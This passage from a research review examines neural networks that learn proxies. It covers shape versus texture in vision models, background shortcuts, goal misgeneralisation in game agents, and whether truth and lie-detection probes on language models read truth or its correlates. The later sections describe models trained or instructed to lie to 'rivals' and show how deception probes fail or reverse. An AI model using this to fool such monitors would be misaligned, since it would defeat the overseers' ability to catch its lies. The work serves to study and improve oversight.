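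In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether networks use whole shapes. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures. The two pictures in each pair contain the same 16 square pieces in different arrangements, so that one might show a wolf and the other an elephant. A network gets credit only if it recognises both. There are nine categories, so guessing would succeed about once in 81 tries.

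The two pictures in each pair are made of the same pieces, so neither the texture nor the bits of outline inside the pieces can distinguish them. The test therefore doesn't depend on whether small features count as texture or shape. A standard ResNet-50 recognised both pictures in only 16.7% of pairs (its anagram score), which is consistent with heavy dependence on local texture or outline. Training on repainted pictures and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across 86 networks, the anagram score predicted how much a network relied on the object instead of the background (a correlation of 0.76) better than shape bias did (0.32).

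*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a test using pictures of scenes whose parts together form a larger, hidden shape that people recognise easily. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures named the hidden shape in 14% of them, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and its internal representations still grouped the pictures mainly by scene. Removing texture as a useful cue had made the network classify by shape when shape and texture conflicted, but had not made it much better at detecting how the parts of a picture fit together.

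### Newer networks

Some kinds of image model still typically prefer texture, but others no longer do. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks still mostly follow texture on a new set of conflict images, and that using language to guide their training shifts them markedly towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that models that learn to generate images lean more towards shape than ordinary CNNs do, though the results vary greatly by kind of object.

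Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, also tend to favour shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8% when such models chose from a list of categories. CLIP, which many of these models use to process images, scored about 60%. The researchers varied one model's shape bias from 49% to 72% by changing only the wording of the question, with little effect on its accuracy. Since the model's weights stayed the same, its shape bias depends on the question as well as the model.

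Models differ more on anagrams. Doshi and colleagues compared two vision transformers of the same size with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. One had learned from labelled pictures and solved 23.6% of the anagram pairs. The other, SigLIP, had learned to match pictures with text and solved 77.8%. DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, solved 61.1%, so a model can do well without training on text. Blocking the exchange of information between distant parts of the picture in DINOv2's middle layers sharply reduced its score, while blocking it between neighbouring parts made little difference.

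The order of clear and unclear training pictures also affects shape bias. Lu and colleagues imitated how human sight develops from birth to the age of 25, starting with blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless pictures and gradually making them clearer. This raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.34 to as much as 0.90. A milder version reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than ordinary training. Using the same levels of clarity in random order had a smaller effect. Limiting contrast contributed far more than blurring, which on its own gave a shape bias of only 0.41.

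On the hidden shapes, the best network trained this way was right 36% of the time. General-purpose models did worse, even though they were told to look for a shape. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 21%, GPT-4o 15% and Llama 4 Scout 12%. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these scores don't indicate how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

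## Does the intended variable survive beside the proxy?

When a network acts on a proxy, the intended variable may be missing from its activations, or it may be present but have too little influence on the output. The fault is easier to repair if the variable is present, because adjusting a small part of the network may be enough. Otherwise, the network has to learn the variable from new data.

### Birds on the wrong background

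The standard test case is Waterbirds, a set of artificial images that combine pictures of birds with photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, leaving 240 mismatched images in two groups, the smaller of which has 56. Average accuracy stays high even when a model fails on groups this small, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background.

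Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on several versions of these data. They then tested it on ordinary images and on images in which plain grey replaced the background:

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
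| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that saw no exceptions in training did very badly when bird and background disagreed. When the background was removed, it was almost as accurate as a network that had never had a background to rely on. Its weights were the same in both tests, so its output must already have depended on the bird in the first. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's scores for an image were roughly the sum of its scores for the background alone and for the bird alone. If the background contributes 3 points towards "waterbird" and the bird contributes 2 towards "landbird", the network wrongly answers "waterbird". Without the background, the bird's 2 points are enough for it to answer "landbird".

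This suggests a cheap repair. In last-layer retraining, researchers keep every other layer fixed, discard the last one and fit a new one on a small set of held-out examples with equal numbers from each group. The new layer is a linear probe for the core variable, and its reading becomes the network's answer. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on four benchmarks:

| Task | Shortcut | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
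|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences are related | negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments: toxic comment or not | mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fall because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut is useful. The gains also vary widely. In a related test, retraining the last layer on repainted ImageNet pictures raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21% to 34%. Training the whole network on those pictures gave 81%.

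The ResNet-50 in the Waterbirds experiment may have kept the core variable from pretraining on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of birds, instead of learning it beside the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the shortcut, and the bottom half showed the object that determined the label. When the halves agreed in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer recovered the core variable almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut, so the core variable can survive without pretraining.

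### What the repair depends on

Some training methods can also reduce a network's use of shortcuts. Group DRO, for example, minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether such methods produce better internal features or only weight the same features better. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of each network, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%, so group DRO's advantage had come almost entirely from the last layer.

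The choice of network and pretraining affected the features more. Izmailov and colleagues reached 97% on Waterbirds with ConvNext, a newer pretrained network.

Some earlier work had reported that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out examples are as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by varying the ratio of exceptions to typical examples in both sets. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set had the better balance, and its results were close to those from training the whole network on data with that balance. A network can therefore contain the core variable, but the new last layer still needs examples that show which variable is core.

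Rescaling the activations can provide part of the benefit without such examples. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain in terms of variance why the max-margin solution favours amplified cues. Let *λₖ* be the variance of the activations along direction *k*, and let *vₖ* be the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to a variance of 1. Among the classifiers that get every example right by a fixed margin, the max-margin solution has the smallest value of

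*Σ vₖ² / λₖ*.

Using a direction with a variance of 16 therefore incurs one-sixteenth of the penalty for making equal use of a direction with a variance of 1. Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the activations so that all directions are uncorrelated and have the same variance.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points without using background labels. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the shortcut is negation words. Holstege and colleagues suggest that these may not be a simple feature in this sense. Whitening relies on high-variance directions carrying the shortcut, which is not guaranteed.

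Hill et al. and Holstege et al. ran their main experiments on ResNet-50 and BERT. Both networks are old and much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear how far the results extend to them.

### When the core variable is too weak to recover

Retraining the last layer can fail if the shortcut predicts the label perfectly in training. Networks trained on two-part images of this kind had a worst-group accuracy of 0% before retraining. A new last layer still separated the core objects well when they were handwritten 7s and 9s, or coats and dresses. It failed when they were photographs of cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than the 0s and 1s that served as the shortcut.

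Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) explain in *Complexity Matters* how the strength of the correlation and the difficulty of the core variable combine. In one of their experiments, the label depends on whether an even or odd number of ten particular bits are set. The shortcut, the same property of four other bits, is much easier to learn and matches the label with probability *λ*.

Suppose that the network has learned only the shortcut and gives its answer the appropriate probability, *λ*. On the share *λ* of examples where the shortcut is right, the remaining error is 1 − *λ*. On the other examples, it is *λ*. The average error left to drive further learning is

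*λ*(1 − *λ*) + (1 − *λ*)*λ* = 2*λ*(1 − *λ*).

A network that has learned nothing gives each answer a probability of ½, so its average error is ½. The initial learning signal for the core variable is therefore 4*λ*(1 − *λ*) times what it would be without the shortcut. This factor is 36% for *λ* = 0.9, 4% for *λ* = 0.99 and 0% for *λ* = 1.

A simpler shortcut weakens the training signal for the core variable earlier, so the network takes longer to learn that variable. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the networks eventually learned the core variable even at *λ* = 0.99. With real datasets, which are limited, slower learning leads to worse results. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a linear shortcut can stop a network from learning a core variable that depends on whether two bits differ, even when there is enough data to learn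 it without the shortcut.

The networks retained the shortcut after learning the core variable. When the correlation was strong, Qiu and colleagues could still decode the shortcut after long training. The networks had also formed two largely separate groups of neurons, one for each variable. This separation suits last-layer retraining, which worked mostly by reducing the weights on the shortcut's neurons.

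The repair is much harder if the two variables share a direction and form a mixture. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, show that this can happen when the core variable is a noisy guide to the label. In their model, the label is the core signal plus noise with variance *η_c²*, and the shortcut is the label plus noise with variance *η_s²*. The best predictor on the training data gives the core signal the weight

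*α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)*

and gives the shortcut the remaining 1 − *α*.

Consider a network with one internal feature that combines the two variables in these proportions. After the correlation breaks, the shortcut contributes only noise. A new last layer can rescale the feature but can't separate its parts:

| Noise variance, core | Noise variance, shortcut | Feature after training | Feature rescaled to restore the core signal |
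|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 core + 0.2 shortcut | 1 core + 0.25 shortcut |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 core + 0.8 shortcut | 1 core + 4 shortcut |

In the second case, restoring the core signal multiplies the shortcut's noise by 4. Ye and colleagues also found the problem in image networks. When the core variable was noisier than the shortcut, ordinary training made a pretrained network's features worse for last-layer retraining. Waterbirds is a favourable case because the bird always determines the label, while the background doesn't match the label 5% of the time.

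When the last layer fails, earlier layers may still carry the core variable. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that earlier layers are often far more useful than the last when the data change. Classifiers trained on those layers without examples from the new data often did about as well as retraining the last layer with such examples.

### The coin at the end of the level

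Similar failures occur in reinforcement learning, where training strengthens the actions that lead an agent to reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Only the coin gave a reward, and in training it was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still skilfully reached the right end and generally ignored the coin.

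Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in the new environment but earns little reward because it behaves as if it had a different goal. Repeatedly running into enemies would be a different failure, a loss of the ability to play.

The share of coins collected is misleading because an agent that runs to the right will often touch the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels. A baseline for collecting it by accident was 55.5%, so the coin had little effect on where the agent went.

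Since the coin had always been next to a wall, the agent might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, so "move right" is the better description of its behaviour. But the agent also has a critic, which estimates future reward during training, and the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different proxies.

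The critic's average estimate did not clearly depend on whether the coin was visible. But a map of the pixels that affected the estimate highlighted both the coin and the wall, so the coin may still have had some influence.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked for the coin in the agent's internal state. They trained a helper that chose, at each step, between the action of the faulty agent and that of an expert trained on moved coins. One version of the helper received the picture of the game, and another received only the activations from the faulty agent's second-to-last layer:

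| What the helper received | Calls to the expert, coin visible | Calls to the expert, no coin visible |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| The agent's activations | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The second helper tended to call the expert near ledges, where coins often lay, whether or not a coin was there. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's state does not represent the coin at all.

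This evidence is indirect. Calling the expert near ledges already worked very well, so training would have done little to make the second helper use a faint coin signal, even if one was available. The helper could have learned a shortcut, just as the agent did. Training probes on several layers to predict the coin's position would be a more direct test.

### The cheese and the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the mouse went to that corner in new mazes and ignored cheese elsewhere.

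In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these networks, which had been trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close by in the picture, even after accounting for the number of steps to reach it.

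About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a grid that covers the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze, which is called an interchange intervention. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move still changed in 11%, so the channels carry something besides the position of the cheese. But they affect the mouse's route mainly through that position.

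Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than changing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Mini and colleagues identified circuits only for the cheese, so it is less clear how the network represents the other goal, the corner.

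The maze network therefore has a representation of the intended target that researchers can use to redirect the network without further training. The CoinRun agent probably doesn't, although the evidence is weaker. The difference probably comes from what training required. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right end of the level during training, so an agent could earn every reward without detecting the coin. In the maze, going to the corner only brought the mouse near the cheese, and it still had to find the right square.

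The same reasoning suggests that Waterbirds is a poor guide to agents trained from scratch. A pretrained network can already represent the core variable, and that representation may survive later training that never requires it.

### Which proxy an agent learns

We can't always tell which proxy an agent will learn, even from the full details of its training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

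*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the task. The agents receive a picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and a yellow object appears in both the red and green channels. Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem. This makes sense if some agents had learned to find the yellow line mainly through the green channel and others through the red one.

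These agents differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial weights and the mazes they saw. One agent in a group of 512 had a strong preference that none of the others shared, yet it solved the mazes just as well. An explanation of one agent's behaviour may not apply to another agent trained the same way.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict such preferences from an agent's training history. It trains agents to seek one object, or two objects in successive stages, and then makes them choose between two objects. The proposed model has a few quantities that change during training as associations do in psychological models of learning.

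### How much variety is enough

Agents learn to handle new obstacles in CoinRun because the levels all have different layouts, but in the standard levels the coin is always at the right end. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and a higher share reduced it further.

In Waterbirds, by contrast, 5% of the training images are exceptions, yet a network trained in the ordinary way still fails on such images at test time. This may be because the network can memorise the 240 exceptions in the training set, whereas a game that keeps generating new levels produces too many to memorise.

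In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere in it. Agents in the maze needed more varied training. As Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region that contained the cheese, agents got better at finding it elsewhere, but they still used the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large.

Following the proxy may hurt performance more in the coin game than in the cheese game. An agent that runs straight to the right end can miss a coin on the way and get no reward. A mouse that heads for the corner first is still close to the cheese and loses only a few steps, so training does little to discourage the habit.

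A proxy can also persist because it is a necessary step towards the goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still tended to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Training on new layouts with the same scarcity of keys would not have corrected this.

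Designers may not know in advance which levels would expose a proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training designed to keep an agent's largest regret small, where regret is the gap between the reward it earns and the most it could have earned. A competent agent that follows a proxy has its largest regret on levels where doing so fails to achieve the goal, so the training can give those levels more weight even when they are rare. The agents that still failed generally scored well on the proxy goal, which indicates that they remained capable but pursued the wrong goal.

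## Do truth probes read truth or something that accompanies it?

A probe that could read from a language model's activations whether a statement is true would help people catch the model's mistakes and lies. Many researchers have trained probes to do this, and some report nearly perfect scores. But true statements also tend to be more probable as text than false ones, and a model that follows its instructions normally produces them. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a probe reads truth or one of its correlates.

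### Truth and the word "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann soon found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes a warning from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark that such probes might be identifying "other features that correlate with truth on their training data". Marks and Tegmark also reported a linear "truth direction" that carried over between topics and sentence forms.

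Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the trouble with negation in 2024. Let *τ* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In their model, which *Social Priors* (2026) also uses, the activations are approximately

*h = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P*,

where *μ* is the average for the topic, *t_G* is a general truth direction and *t_P* is a direction that depends on polarity. Apart from a constant, a probe with weights *w* then gives the score

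*τ (w·t_G + p w·t_P)*.

On affirmative statements *τp* equals *τ*, so a probe trained only on these can rely on either direction. On negated statements the second term changes sign, and the probe's ranking reverses if *w·t_P* is larger than *w·t_G*. Statements about cities show what the second direction could be tracking:

| Statement | *τ* (true?) | *p* (affirmative?) | *τp* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
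| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last column is +1 whenever the city is in the country, regardless of what the sentence says about them. A probe can score perfectly on affirmative statements by detecting whether the city and country match.

The balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured it at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction explained more. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities behaved as the formula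 predicts. Between layers 4 and 10, they were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones, and in the middle layers they worked well on both.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failures on negated statements to the language model rather than the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently, but two choices weaken the evidence. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success, and each model was probed at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B that was around layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, so a later layer might have given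 a better result.

Bao and colleagues also checked whether the probes could have produced the separation by themselves. On statements about animals, probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with a randomly weighted model and 1.0 with the trained model. The probes were therefore reading something the model had learned, although this test can't show whether it was truth.

### How far a truth direction carries

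The direction that works for simple facts does not work for every kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues could read the truth of simple facts from fairly early layers, but the truth of equations such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" only from much later ones. Probes trained on simple facts did poorly on counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names.

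The model's activations did contain information about these counts. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached an AUROC of 0.82 on them, but one trained on two-city statements reached only 0.57. With two cities, the model can check each fact separately without counting, which may be why that probe didn't transfer to five-city statements.

The prompt can also affect a probe's direction and how well the probe transfers. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the probe's direction became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Probes trained on equations with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it.

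Transfer between datasets is hard to interpret because topic, style and difficulty usually all change together. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, changed these one at a time. They took 500 questions from a medical exam, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles, from textbook prose to casual internet English. Probes trained on the textbook style had an average AUROC of 0.775 on new questions in four small language models. The score then fell by these amounts:

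| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Exam (MMLU-medical) | 0.12 |
| Exam (MedMCQA) | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, the probes were little better than chance. Rewriting 100 of its questions in the original exam's format made almost no difference (0.559 compared with 0.561), so the format was not the cause, and the combined effects of style and specialty were too small to explain the drop. Mishra and colleagues conclude, by elimination, that the most likely cause is how the exam's writers wrote the wrong answers. If so, the probes had partly learned what wrong answers look like in one exam. Even on the original exam, they tended to reject correct sentences that contained an explicit negation.

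### The ally and the rival

Nobody knows exactly which correlate a probe has picked up in these experiments. Jayabahu's game makes the alternative to truth explicit. In the game, a language model is supposed to tell a secret bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. The system prompt gives the bit, for example by saying that an "access flag" is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. Every trial has a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so that the letter the model outputs does not reveal the bit.

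| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The secret bit and the prescribed answer always match on ally trials. Fitting a probe to either label on these trials therefore gives the same weights, and the resulting probe could be described as a probe for either one.

The two names imply opposite predictions on rival trials. Pick at random one rival trial in which the bit is 1 and one in which it is 0. Let *P₊* be the chance that the probe scores the first higher, *P₋* the chance that it scores it lower, and *P₀* the chance of a tie. As a truth probe, it has

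*AUROC(truth) = P₊ + ½P₀*.

The prescribed answer is 0 when the bit is 1 and 1 when the bit is 0. The same scores, judged as predictions of the prescribed answer, therefore have

*AUROC(prescribed answer) = P₋ + ½P₀*.

The probe must score one trial higher than the other or tie them, so *P₊ + P₋ + P₀* = 1 and the two AUROCs add up to 1. This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any language model.

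Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the last layer, the probe fitted to ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth across three training runs, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Someone who saw it only as a truth probe might have concluded that the model had hidden or lost the truth. Other researchers had reported averages of 0.376 and 0.374 for probes on deceptive models, which could lead to the same conclusion. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains those results.

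A linear probe fitted to ally and rival trials together, on the same activations, had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs. It can't be computing the bit from the speaker and the prescribed answer alone. The bit flips when only one of them changes, just as a disc's colour in Othello flips when only "mine or yours" or the player to move changes, and no linear rule can calculate such a combination. The activations must therefore contain the bit in some other form that a linear probe can read.

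Jayabahu admits that this comparison changes the number of training examples as well as separating the two labels. The mixed probe had about 700 examples and the ally probe about 350, and no comparison used equal numbers, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the labels. The scores also cover only rival trials, where reversing the ally probe would give 0.994. A single probe that works for both speakers would be much more useful, but Jayabahu did not keep the results on new ally trials that could confirm that the mixed probe does.

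The bit also appeared in the prompt, so the mixed probe may read a stored copy of the input rather than something the model worked out. In a variation of the game, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A mixed probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but on the inferred bit it stayed at chance until after layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. That delay is evidence against copying. But the models in this version lied to rivals only some of the time, and three attempts to use rewards to train a model to lie reliably failed. Nobody has yet shown the same result in a model that both infers the truth and reliably lies about it.

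The argument from labels also doesn't determine which variable a particular probe follows. Two models learned to give every rival the same answer, whatever the bit was, and probes fitted to ally trials still recovered the truth from them fairly well (0.815 and 0.969). In the reliable liars, these probes had an AUROC of 1.000 at some earlier layers and reversed only at later ones, plausibly because the later activations carry the answer the model is about to give. But when a model never makes a mistake, its actual answer always matches the prescribed one, so the experiment can't separate those two variables either.

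### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers often fit a new probe for each prompt or model and compare the scores. Jayabahu shows that differences in the scores may come from the probes. He instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, wording the instruction 15 different ways and leaving the model's weights unchanged. He fitted one probe to ally trials under a standard instruction, froze it, and tested it under the other 14. He also fitted a new probe to the ally trials under each instruction.

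| | Refitted probe | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| Range across the 14 instructions | 0.080 to 1.000 | 0.875 to 1.000 |
| Instruction with the largest gap | 0.080 | 0.986 |

For the instruction with the largest gap, both probes classified every new ally trial correctly but ranked the same rival trials in nearly opposite orders. The usual check, accuracy on new examples of the same kind, could not have revealed this difference. How often the model lied didn't explain it, because another instruction made the model lie almost exactly as often, on about 80% of rival trials, and the refitted probe for that instruction scored 0.998.

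A frozen probe can miss information that a new probe would find. A probe fitted to the version of the game that states a bit, then frozen, fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while new probes fitted to the inferred-bit version reached 1.000. Because a frozen probe tests only the old direction, while refitting searches for any direction that works, comparing the two helps show whether the model's representation has changed.

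### When the instruction is the label

According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), the standard training data for deception probes is pairs of examples in which a model is instructed either to be honest or to deceive. The label records which instruction the model received, which may differ from whether it lied.

Jayabahu calculates how often these two labels agree. Let *d_h* be the model's rate of lying when told to be honest and *d_d* its rate when told to deceive. With equal numbers of both instructions, the labels agree on a share

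*γ = ½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]*

of the examples. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of the relevant trials when told to be honest and on 68.8% when told to deceive, so the labels agreed on 78.5%. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so they agreed on 100%. The more obedient the model, the harder it is to tell a lie detector from an instruction detector.

*The Geometry of Lies* lists other variables that probes have picked up, including text probability, style and whether a scenario involves deception. To find out which variable a probe follows, researchers need examples in which truth and the suspected correlate predict different probe outputs.

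### Lies told in character

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built such examples with role-play. They wrote system prompts for 15 personas who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Three language models each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses. The researchers count a response as a lie if it contradicts the answer the ordinary assistant consistently gives when it has no reason to lie.

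In these data, a probe could succeed just by recognising the system prompt, because every false answer follows a persona's prompt and every true one follows the assistant's. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the persona's prompt. The true answer is then the one that breaks character, and it is usually the less probable text. Three further datasets each set truth against a single correlate:

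- **Likelihood:** the model plays a quiz in which wrong answers earn points. After many rounds of mostly wrong answers, another wrong answer is more probable than a right one.
- **Persona belief:** the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that her reply may or may not agree with this belief.
- **Instruction compliance:** the model must give 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true reply, "(13)", breaks the rule, while the false reply, "[11]", follows it.

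They tested eight earlier probes and a version of one of them adapted to chat. The table gives the AUROCs for truth on Llama 3.3 70B, with each probe described by its training data:

| Training data | Own prompts | Persona's prompt for both | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
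| True facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| True facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a motive to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
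| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one test. The compliance test was the hardest, and all but one of the probes scored below chance on it. The remaining probe ranked every pair in the persona-belief test backwards.

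The training data explain some of these failures. The two sets that pair facts with instructions contain only true statements, so a probe can't learn to recognise falsehood from their labels. Stating a fact obeys an instruction to be honest and disobeys an instruction to lie, so "honest" and "obedient" are the same label throughout. Both probes reversed when the true reply in the compliance test was the disobedient one.

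That can't be the whole explanation, because the probe trained on plain statements, with no instructions in its training data, did just as badly. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat honesty as one of their rules, so that a false statement and a broken rule look alike in the activations. The probes could also be tracking whether a reply is acceptable, which would lead to the same failure because "(13)" is true but still a bad reply to the request.

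The same training data can also produce different probes in different models. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt scored 0.032 on the compliance test in Llama 3.3 70B but 0.989 in Gemma 3 27B. A researcher therefore can't predict from the training data alone which correlate a probe will track.

### A probe trained on disobedient truths

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on simple facts in three equally common formats: affirmative statements, negated statements, and questions for which the system prompt dictated the answer. For example, the system prompt told the model always to answer "No", and the user asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers inserted both possible answers and labelled "Yes" as honest, although the model assigned more than 99% of the probability to the obedient answer, "No". In these examples, the true answer was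 therefore both disobedient and unlikely.

The perfect scores on those two confounder tests are unsurprising, since the training data separate the same variables. The persona results are better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. But part of the improvement came from reading a different token. The earlier probe for plain statements read the last token of the statement. Moving it to the token that marks the end of the model's turn raised its score from 0.607 to 0.898 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. The disobedient examples account for most of the remaining rise to 0.976 and almost all the improvement on compliance.

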